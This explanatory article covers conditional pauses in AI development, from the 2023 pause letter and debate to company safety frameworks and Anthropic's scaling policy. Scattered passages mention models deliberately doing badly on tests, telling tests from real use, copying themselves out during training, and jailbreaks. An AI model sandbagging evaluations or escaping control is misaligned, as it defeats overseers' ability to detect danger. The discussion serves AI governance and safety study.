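# Conditional pauses in AI development: stopping when dangerous capabilities appear

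## What a conditional pause is, and how it differs from pausing now

A conditional pause in AI development is a commitment by a company or government to stop building more capable AI systems if specified warning signs appear, and to resume only after the developer has shown adequate safeguards. The warning sign is usually a dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Development continues as normal until a model shows that ability.

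The idea of a conditional pause grew out of an argument over scaling, the practice of making AI models more capable by training them with more computing power, more data or better methods. Many researchers fear that scaling will produce a model that helps people build mass-casualty weapons, or that escapes human control, before anyone knows how to prevent it. Some of them want an immediate pause, whatever current systems can do. The best-known call for one is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. A conditional pause appeals more to people who think developers can safely build on today's models but don't trust them to decide calmly once a dangerous one is nearly finished. An anonymous researcher argued for it in an online debate in September 2023, and the developer Anthropic published a version of it the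 same month. It is also loosely called an "if-then pause", "pause-if" or "conditional slowdown", though a developer can slow down without stopping.

### The five components

The trigger is the observable condition that starts the pause. It is usually a capability threshold, which describes something a model must not be able to do unless protections are in place. The main way to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. The commitment also has to specify what stops, which could be training larger models, all work that raises capability, or only the release of a product. These options differ enormously in how much the developer gives up. The restart condition is what the developer must show before resuming. Finally, someone has to enforce the commitment, whether the company's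 own executives, its board, an outside auditor or a state.

A state can enforce a pause only if it has the means. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, outlines what that would take. Governments would limit the computing power used for training, gather every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go nowhere else. The paper also gives a reason to set the trigger early. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch even the small clusters that could run it, so it would be far easier not to train the model at all.

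### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with the evaluation nonprofit METR on the first proposals of this type in 2023, discussed if-then commitments in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. These are promises of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have Y in place". In the case he works through in detail, X is standing in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. If a model supplied that expertise to anyone who asked, the main remaining barrier would be lack of motive.

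Karnofsky sets the trigger, which he calls a tripwire, at the point where a model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance could mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference.

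It is hard to measure how much a model would help amateurs make and release a weapon. The ideal experiment would give one group basic equipment and the model, give a control group the equipment alone, and see who succeeded, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, to learn where advice helps most. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is quick and cheap and was the most common method when Karnofsky wrote. Question sets are mainly useful for ruling out danger. A model that does badly on something much easier than the real task probably cannot do the real task, but a high score is only weak evidence that it can. Even a low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly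 or gave it too few tools. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire rather than when it is plainly past it.

When a model reaches the tripwire, its developer must meet two requirements, and must stop only if it cannot meet them. It may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet these requirements must not deploy or even store such a model, so it can hardly train one. Karnofsky notes that, in practice, the developer would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear, before it reaches the tripwire.

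The pause then ends when the missing safeguards are in place. A red team (people whose job is to break the protections) would certify the deployment safeguards only after trying and failing to break them. For security, he points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND, which match levels of protection to different kinds of thief.

Enforcement is the least developed part of the example. In 2024, companies enforced their own commitments, with some reporting to boards and some plans for outside audits. Karnofsky hoped that industry standards would follow, and then regulation, perhaps within about two years. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer may drop the commitment if a rival that ignores it is close to building more capable models. The clause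 addresses the worry that only careful developers would stop, but it also makes the pause depend on how the least careful serious competitor behaves.

### When the "then" is a safeguard

An if-then commitment of this sort need never produce a pause. If the safeguards are ready in time, the developer installs them and carries on. That is mostly how such commitments work now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries, treat if-then commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. What they undertake to do at the most serious risk levels varies a good deal, as this selection from the survey shows:

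| Developer | Level | What the developer undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards and security meet a set standard |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| Magic | Critical capability threshold | Run further tests and add protections, or halt development |
| Naver | High risk | Withhold the system from deployment |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | Withhold the model from the public unless mitigations are in place |
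| Microsoft | High or Critical | Carry out further review and mitigation |

Only the first three rows mention stopping development, and Magic offers it as one option among several. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. These developers responded by strengthening safeguards. If-then commitments are meant to prompt such responses, so not every one is a promise to pause. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed and never trigger the commitment.

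Companies that write about stopping often use weak language. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether the company has a clear policy of halting development when it cannot achieve the required safeguards. No company scored above 50 percent on that criterion, and eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it depends on what other models can already do. Anthropic was among the four top scorers because it promised to pause training, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

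These grades are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document, but the document is the standard outsiders can hold it to. Stelling and colleagues found that these documents typically give executives final authority. OpenAI reserves all final decisions to its leadership, including decisions to accept leftover risk. This became pressing in August 2026, when the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a coming model might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

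### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all labs to immediately stop, for at least six months, training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The request did not depend on a dangerous capability appearing. The signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

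The open letter set the threshold at GPT-4 because that model was at the frontier. The proposed pause didn't require anyone to show that GPT-4 or its successor could do anything catastrophic. The signatories objected that labs were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand or control. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that "more powerful" could be measured by computation, with a pause applying to training runs above some amount. An inspector can check computation far more easily than the quality of a model's advice on weapons, but computation is only a loose guide to danger.

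The conditions for resuming are less clear. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Read strictly, that is a demanding condition for resuming, but the signatories never said that training must stay halted if the protocols were not ready after six months. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the wider governance reforms it wanted would take longer than that.

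The labs did not pause. Nine days after the letter's date, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai was not ready to stop. In September, Axios reported in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the work was "still charging ahead", though its reporters credited the letter with making deep fears about AI respectable in public. The training runs kept growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5.0 × 10²⁵, and xAI's later Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶, some 22 times as many as GPT-4. By mid-2025 the group had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Some of its estimates could be off by a factor of two or more, but that matters little against a 22-fold gap.

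### Starting conditions, ending conditions and the burden of proof

By September 2023 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was wording the demand differently. The Decoder quotes him as wanting a pause on anything more powerful than existing models "until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards". This version replaced the six-month limit with a condition for resuming development, but it still had no condition for starting the pause.

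The institute's next big appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, is structured the same way. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and the Future of Life Institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He said it merely requires adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*,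 2026).

A conditional pause differs from pausing now in who bears the burden of proof. Before the trigger is met, anyone who wants to stop development has to show that it is dangerous, so training continues if the evidence is unclear. After the trigger is met, developers have to show that it is safe to resume, and the pause stays in place if the evidence is unclear. If a prohibition is already in force and ends only when a condition is met, developers bear that burden from the start.

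The wording of the trigger also affects the burden of proof. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. A developer that pauses only when tests demonstrate the ability can therefore continue while the results are uncertain. A more cautious trigger requires it to act whenever tests cannot rule the ability out, as several developers did in 2025 when they added safeguards.

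Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected to the restart condition in the 2025 statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reproduces the exchange in his blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball would have kept silent about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever", but "until proven safe" worried him. He could not see how existing research could proceed under such a rule, and he feared that enforcing it worldwide would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Another respondent pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe, and do so without centralising power.

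Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept reducing the risk to a tolerable level. This standard is more workable, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a developer has met it. He also argues that people who think superintelligence is far off have little to fear from the prohibition, since it would affect only projects that might plausibly produce one. Identifying those projects would still require capability tests with much the same weaknesses as the ones in Karnofsky's example.

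## The case made in the September 2023 AI Pause Debate

In September 2023, eleven people agreed to debate whether to push for a pause in AI development. They included AI researchers, policy specialists and a campaigner for a pause. The debate took place on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) summed it up in *Pause For Thought*, where he wrote that most participants "posted their manifesto and went home". He said everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible or whether it would help.

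An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab made the fullest case for a conditional pause. The essay, which EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists as "Aim for conditional pauses", appeared on 25 September, late enough to answer the other contributors. It was about government regulation, so some of its arguments do not apply to the voluntary conditional pauses that companies have since promised.

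### From full speed to a permanent ban

The researcher ranked five policies by how good each would be if it succeeded, ignoring for the moment whether it was feasible. AGI, in the last row, stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

| Policy | How it works | The researcher's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full steam ahead | Labs scale as fast as they can and test for safety only where that does not slow them down | Bad, with a drastically higher risk of extinction |
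| Iterative deployment | Labs release systems, watch for harm, fix what they find and withdraw a release if necessary | Better than full steam ahead |
| Conditional pause | Capability gains stop at a tested threshold until the developer shows that the risk will not arise | Much better than iterative deployment |
| Unconditional temporary pause | Governments ban models above a computing limit, and lower the limit every year | Clearly worse than a conditional pause, and possibly worse than iterative deployment |
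| Unconditional permanent pause | Governments ban all progress towards AGI, including new training methods and better chips | Tentatively the best, but unrealistic |

The permanent ban ranks so high because a world that could coordinate well enough to keep it could probably handle its other problems too, and so would need AGI less urgently. The researcher would also have accepted a ban with one exception, a tightly monitored government project to build safe AGI, but not a ban that relied on extreme surveillance. Since hardly anyone thought a permanent ban was available, the essay argues for the conditional pause as the best remaining option.

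The limit in a temporary ban has to fall over time because dangerous models get cheaper to build. The researcher cited estimates that better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, and that better hardware cut the price of computation by a factor of 1.32. Together, these would cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of about 3.3 each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $9 million after two years and less than $1 million after four.

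Alexander sorted the contributors' positions differently. A "simple pause" is a fixed halt like the one in the March letter, and the organisers found nobody to defend it. A "regulatory pause" lasts until governments have set up an agency to license new models. A "total stop" has no planned end, and some contributors wanted no pause at all. He placed the anonymous essay under "surgical pause", which means stopping just before AI becomes dangerous and for as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows. If China were two years behind the West, he wrote, the right length would be 1.9999 years. But people may not know how close the danger is or how big the lead is. A conditional pause addresses the uncertainty about timing by using test results to decide when to stop.

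### A trigger in numbers

The essay's example of a trigger is autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help. ARC Evals, now called METR, had broken this ability down into smaller tasks. Under the proposed rule, a developer would pause when its model could do at least 80 percent of these tasks, succeeding at each at least 80 percent of the time.

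A model at that level could not yet replicate reliably. If replication requires all ten subtasks in a row and failures are independent, a model that managed each one 80 percent of the time would complete the whole sequence in only about 11 percent of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power). A model that could not do two of the subtasks at all would never complete the sequence alone. The gap between the trigger and the real danger is the "room for error" that the researcher wanted in the rule. Like Karnofsky's buffer, it allows for tests that understate what a model can do and for improvements made after the test.

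The gap is smaller than it looks, though, if failed attempts have no consequences for the model. With an 11 percent chance of success on each attempt, it would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

In the comments, the researcher defended an even simpler trigger, a pause once a model passes 10 of the 12 tasks that ARC Evals then used. The chance of a model escaping control before it reached that score seemed "negligible" to the researcher, who thought the bar could go higher. The rule could fail if a model copied itself out of the developer's computers during training or testing, or if it deliberately did badly on the tests. The researcher thought both would be extremely difficult, probably beyond what a human could manage in the model's position. Deliberate failure now looks less remote, because Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly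 distinguish tests from real use, which is one of the steps needed to cheat.

Another commenter worried that better training methods would let a different lab reach the same ability with less computing power, even after the pause began. The researcher pointed out that an immediate pause has the same problem, and proposed continuing to test the strongest existing models during the pause and tightening the limits as methods improved. Developers would also have to withdraw a released model if outsiders found ways to push it past the threshold. That would rule out publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall them.

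### Five reasons to wait

The researcher's first reason for preferring a conditional pause was that it starts later, when safety researchers have stronger models to study. The researcher argued that they would learn more from a month of experiments on a nearly dangerous model than from a month of experiments on GPT-4. Nora Belrose (2023), an AI researcher who opposed any pause, gave historical evidence for this in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories were at best little help. Others in the debate thought some of the early theory had held up well.

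The argument assumes that the total amount of pausing is limited. In a later exchange on the forum, one participant guessed that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help substantially with safety work. Another asked why there should be only one pause, since an early one could build the institutions and precedent for the next. If that is right, an early pause would have value beyond the research done during it.

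The researcher also expected a later pause to last longer, because people should become more willing to stop as models improve and the evidence of danger becomes easier to see. The researcher was "very uncertain" about this, and one commenter pointed out that the cost of stopping grows as well. If a fivefold increase in scale automated another 1 to 7 percent of a country's economy, even a month's delay would be expensive. The researcher replied that fear of risk usually moves governments more than lost growth does, citing the Covid lockdowns, but was more worried about states that come to see powerful AI as vital to national security. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure whether the willingness to stop would grow faster than the cost.

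The third advantage is practical experience. Releasing stronger models shows how people misuse them, and some protections, such as software that flags unusual activity, improve with data from real users. This experience helps most with harms that start small, and less with dangers that appear only in much more capable systems or safeguards that stop working on those systems. The researcher knew of this objection and disagreed with it, but gave no argument against it.

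A conditional pause should also win wider support, since most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system. But they can accept this and still disagree about which systems are very dangerous, which is the actual dispute. An immediate pause was not obviously unpopular either. Holly Elmore, the campaigner in the debate, cited YouGov polls taken soon after the March letter, in which 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause on AI research. The researcher put less trust in polls, noting that 32 percent of Americans say animals should have the same rights as people, while far fewer call themselves vegetarian. The claim about support is more convincing for AI companies, which could accept a conditional pause without cancelling any planned training runs.

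The fifth reason is that a conditional pause is easier to put in place because it requires nobody to give up anything they are already doing. This is an advantage when a legislature is deciding whether to pass a law. In a voluntary promise it is also a weakness, because a company that has given up nothing has provided very little evidence of whether it will stop if dangerous capabilities appear.

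The researcher granted that an immediate pause has four advantages over a conditional one. It is easier to explain, which matters a great deal when a public campaign can convey only "about five words". It is also easier to implement correctly, though governments enforce much more complicated rules all the time. It is harder to game, which the researcher thought might matter in the longer run. Finally, it carries less risk of stopping too late, though a cautious trigger could make that risk tiny. Such a trigger works only if testers find the dangerous ability in time, which a limit on computing power doesn't require.

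### Overhang and racing

The overhang objection is that computing power and ideas pile up during a pause, so progress jumps when it ends. Alexander explained that a halt on training large models does little to slow improvements in training methods and nothing to slow improvements in chips. When the halt ends, developers use all these improvements at once. Researchers then face a much stronger model instead of the several slightly stronger ones they might have studied in turn.

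Belrose estimated that a ten-year pause would leave developers with hardware 16 times better for the price, and a twenty-year pause with hardware 256 times better, because the computation that a given sum buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At the same rate, a six-month pause would add only about 15 percent. Better training methods could matter more over six months. On the researcher's figure of 2.5 times a year, they would add nearly 60 percent if the pause did not slow them. Belrose thought that lifting a pause gradually would reduce the jump but not remove it, and doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule.

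The racing objection is that a pause lets less cautious developers catch up or take the lead, and that careful companies lose the most because they are the most likely to obey. Belrose expected illegal labs to appear in the countries that paused and to train their models on rented hardware abroad, while the least safety-conscious researchers went to work for labs elsewhere. Belrose also expected governments outside the agreement to invest heavily to get ahead while they could.

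The researcher took both objections seriously but thought they were weaker against a conditional pause. One reason was that progress would be slower by the time the pause started, because investment in AI could not keep growing as fast as it had from a low base. This prediction has held up poorly, and the size of Grok-3's training run shows how much room for growth was left. A commenter argued that AI systems able to do AI research would speed progress up again. The researcher replied that the pause should be triggered well before then. The argument therefore works only if the pause is triggered at a low level of capability.

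The other reasons were that a conditional pause is meant to be temporary, and that its wider support would make it easier to enforce on every relevant developer. A short pause does build up less overhang. Wide enforcement would also answer the racing objection, but only if the law covered all the serious competitors. The researcher worried about national rules that would bind careful labs but not foreign ones. A company that promises to stop by itself has no protection from competitors that keep going, so it has a motive for an escape clause like the one Karnofsky described. The researcher still thought overhang and racing seemed less bad than carrying on with a model that might plausibly be very dangerous.

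### The case for starting sooner

David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued that governments should not wait for clear danger before acting. He also thought an immediate temporary pause would be impossible to monitor or enforce. In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) therefore proposed that every country immediately pass a law that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed it. Like a conditional pause, this is a commitment made in advance, but its triggers are a date and a model's size rather than a dangerous capability.

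In a comment on the anonymous essay, Manheim argued that an agreement would arrive far too late if work on it started only when a model failed a test. Climate treaties can take a decade or more to convene, and talks on nuclear arms control take years to begin and then another three or four to finish. The researcher agreed and wanted governments to start work on a conditional pause at once. They still disagreed about whether to ban very large models until the regulator existed. Manheim thought a ban was necessary because nobody could write a clear criterion for too much risk. The researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was itself such a criterion, and a worse one than a test of what a model can do.

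They also differed over when to check a model. The researcher wanted developers to show safety after training, arguing that demanding proof beforehand would either amount to an unconditional pause or push companies into lying. Checking after training makes sense if the danger comes from releasing a model. But if a model could escape during training, a check afterwards would be too late, and safety would depend entirely on tests of earlier, weaker models.

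Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about human extinction from AI, wanted to stop AI development immediately and for a long time. In Bensinger's view, nobody had much idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable, nobody could predict which system would be the first fatal one, and it hardly mattered whether a careful or a careless company built it. If so, the racing objection loses most of its force, and a sudden jump after a pause seems a small additional risk. The researcher strongly disagreed with Bensinger's premise that such AI, if built soon, would almost surely kill everyone. Much of the argument about timing depends on this disagreement, because extra months with stronger models are valuable only if researchers have a reasonable chance of using them to solve the problem.

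A month after the debate, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that a national ban on scaling could be worthwhile, even with weak enforcement at first and no limits on hardware, because of the signal it would send abroad. He had "very low confidence" in this view.

A forum user called Otto questioned whether the two camps were as far apart as they seemed. Otto argued that somebody has to pause once an evaluation finds a dangerous ability, so the choice between evaluations and a pause is mostly about timing. Otto preferred to start early, because stopping is a social process that needs the support of thousands of employees, several governments and the public. Waiting for tests to find a dangerous ability would mean starting that process at the last possible moment, and nobody knows which abilities will prove fatal. Another user replied that each round of tests reduces this uncertainty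 and produces evidence that can persuade sceptics. Otto's later posts, listed in EA Forum's *AI moratorium*, include a proposal for a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" and, in July 2026, a paper on whether a pause is enforceable.

Elmore also argued that winning political support for a pause takes an unknown amount of time, so nobody can plan for one to begin just before superintelligence. Nor does anyone know where that point is, and she thought pausing one step short of it would be precarious. She wanted an indefinite global pause on the most advanced models until it was safe to proceed. She thought the public needed a demand as short as "Pause AI", because a complicated proposal was more likely to be corrupted on its way into law.

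The researcher agreed that a public campaign would have to ask for an unconditional pause, and saw that as a reason not to campaign. The researcher argued that labs under public pressure would do safety work that looked good, while the best research was technical and hard to explain. Elmore expected outside pressure to help the people negotiating inside, as it had in campaigns for animal welfare. The researcher accepted that outside pressure had worked elsewhere, but only where the right policy was fairly clear.

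### Pauses that do not end

Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, was more worried that a pause might become indefinite. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed end date. Scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was meant to last three months, became part of a permanent phase-out.

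Barnett's argument applies to the condition for restarting development after a conditional pause. He saw no way to prove that an AI system was safe, since the main fear was of a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could supply such proof within decades if regulators demanded it. A rule that starts with a narrow test could therefore turn into a ban that nobody had voted for. The researcher's wording, "sufficient evidence that the risk will not arise", is looser than proof, but the essay does not specify how much evidence is sufficient.

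Maintaining an indefinite ban would also get harder every year. Barnett estimated that training a human-level system might eventually take about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and that this much computation already cost only around $1 million. Stopping everyone who could afford it would probably require a global police state. The researcher agreed that this would follow if research and hardware kept improving, but thought governments could ban those improvements too, which seemed far easier than watching everybody.

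### Would companies game the rule?

The researcher predicted that the leading companies would not game a conditional pause in the short term, because they seemed to care at least a little about safety. Later events can partly test this prediction. OpenAI had just promised, in its Superalignment commitment, to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligent AI, and leaders of the main labs had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. A commenter on the essay predicted that labs would instead pass the tests with brittle fixes that added little safety. The researcher conceded that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at least, were best understood as competing for investment and capability, limited by some concern about safety among their leaders. To guard against gaming, the researcher suggested having at least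 three auditors examine each model and paying them according to how much ability they drew out of it.

No government has imposed the rule the researcher had in mind, so no company has had the chance to game it by manipulating the measurement. Voluntary commitments are the nearest substitute, but Stelling and colleagues found loose wording and executive discretion in them, which leave companies little need to cheat on a test. Companies can also change rules they wrote themselves, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise. The Superalignment commitment was also poor evidence of lasting intentions, since OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for it in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

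## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to its withdrawal in 2026

On 19 September 2023, six days before the anonymous essay appeared, Anthropic published the first company policy built on a conditional pause. METR, which had advised the company, explained the general idea a week later in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A responsible scaling policy specifies which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling.

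METR asked developers to set triggers, tests and required protections in advance, and to be prepared to pause if they could not improve their protections quickly enough. It also asked them not to change their policies in a rushed or opaque way. For extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought the pause might have to be indefinite. A company using METR's version of the escape clause would have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR edited the post that October, after readers worried that it made conditional pauses look like a good substitute for an immediate global pause, even if one could be achieved reliably.

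### The first policy

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

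Each level required containment measures before Anthropic could train or store a model, and deployment measures before anyone could use it. The company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

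To avoid training a dangerous model by accident, Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company aimed for its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the tests were accurate, a model that just missed the trigger could grow fourfold before its next test and still have only two-thirds of the effective compute of a dangerous one.

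If a test triggered, Anthropic would continue training only if the containment measures were ready. Otherwise, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If a model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

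Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but said it would use this exception only after consulting governments.

### Was this a pause?

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right". Commenters objected that a checklist doesn't stop development if the company expects to finish it in time. Another critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the promise to pause, and added that the security requirements could trigger a pause by themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces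 the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Hubinger was right that the policy had a trigger and a restart condition, at least for ASL-3. The commenters disputed how likely Anthropic was to miss its own deadline. Hubinger saw a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 Mowshowitz put the market's estimate at about 0 percent.

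Karnofsky took a position between the two sides in *We're Not Ready*. He thought the world should ideally pause at once, but saw responsible scaling policies as something companies might actually adopt. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted the policies to make companies hurry to build safeguards, and to give governments tested practices to write into law. By that standard, a policy succeeds if the company has the required safeguards ready in time, but that outcome is a disappointment for people who accepted continued scaling because they thought the policy would eventually stop it.

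### The first threshold

Anthropic revised its policy several times before it applied the ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) records that in October 2024 the company dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and the tests specified in advance. Success at self-replication tasks would now lead to more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

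Anthropic also widened the emergency exception. It could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, which is close to the excuse it had ruled out in 2023. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

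The burden of proof became stricter, however, because Anthropic now had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule mattered in May 2025, when the company was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the model had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had. The company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to make something like Covid-19, or a more dangerous flu.

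Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), although it had not established that the model needed them. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits would slow a thief down and give the security team a better chance of noticing the theft. Anthropic did not have to pause, because the safeguards were ready.

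Eight days earlier, just before it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet by narrowing the range of attackers it covered. Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Before that, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that few employees could steal the weights and that an attacker was more likely to get past the public model's safeguards than to steal them.

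In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely reported another change. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, including both the capabilities and the tests for early warning signs. By May 2025 it had published the capability thresholds but not the tests. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, and denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board has to approve revisions.

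Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help), because the work needed cooperation from departments with other priorities. Habryka replied that someone could still jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of effort, but said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

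Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for a rewrite the following month. The next thresholds were generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either unilaterally.

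On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which removed the promise. It justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, applying the racing objection from the 2023 debate to its own promise. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

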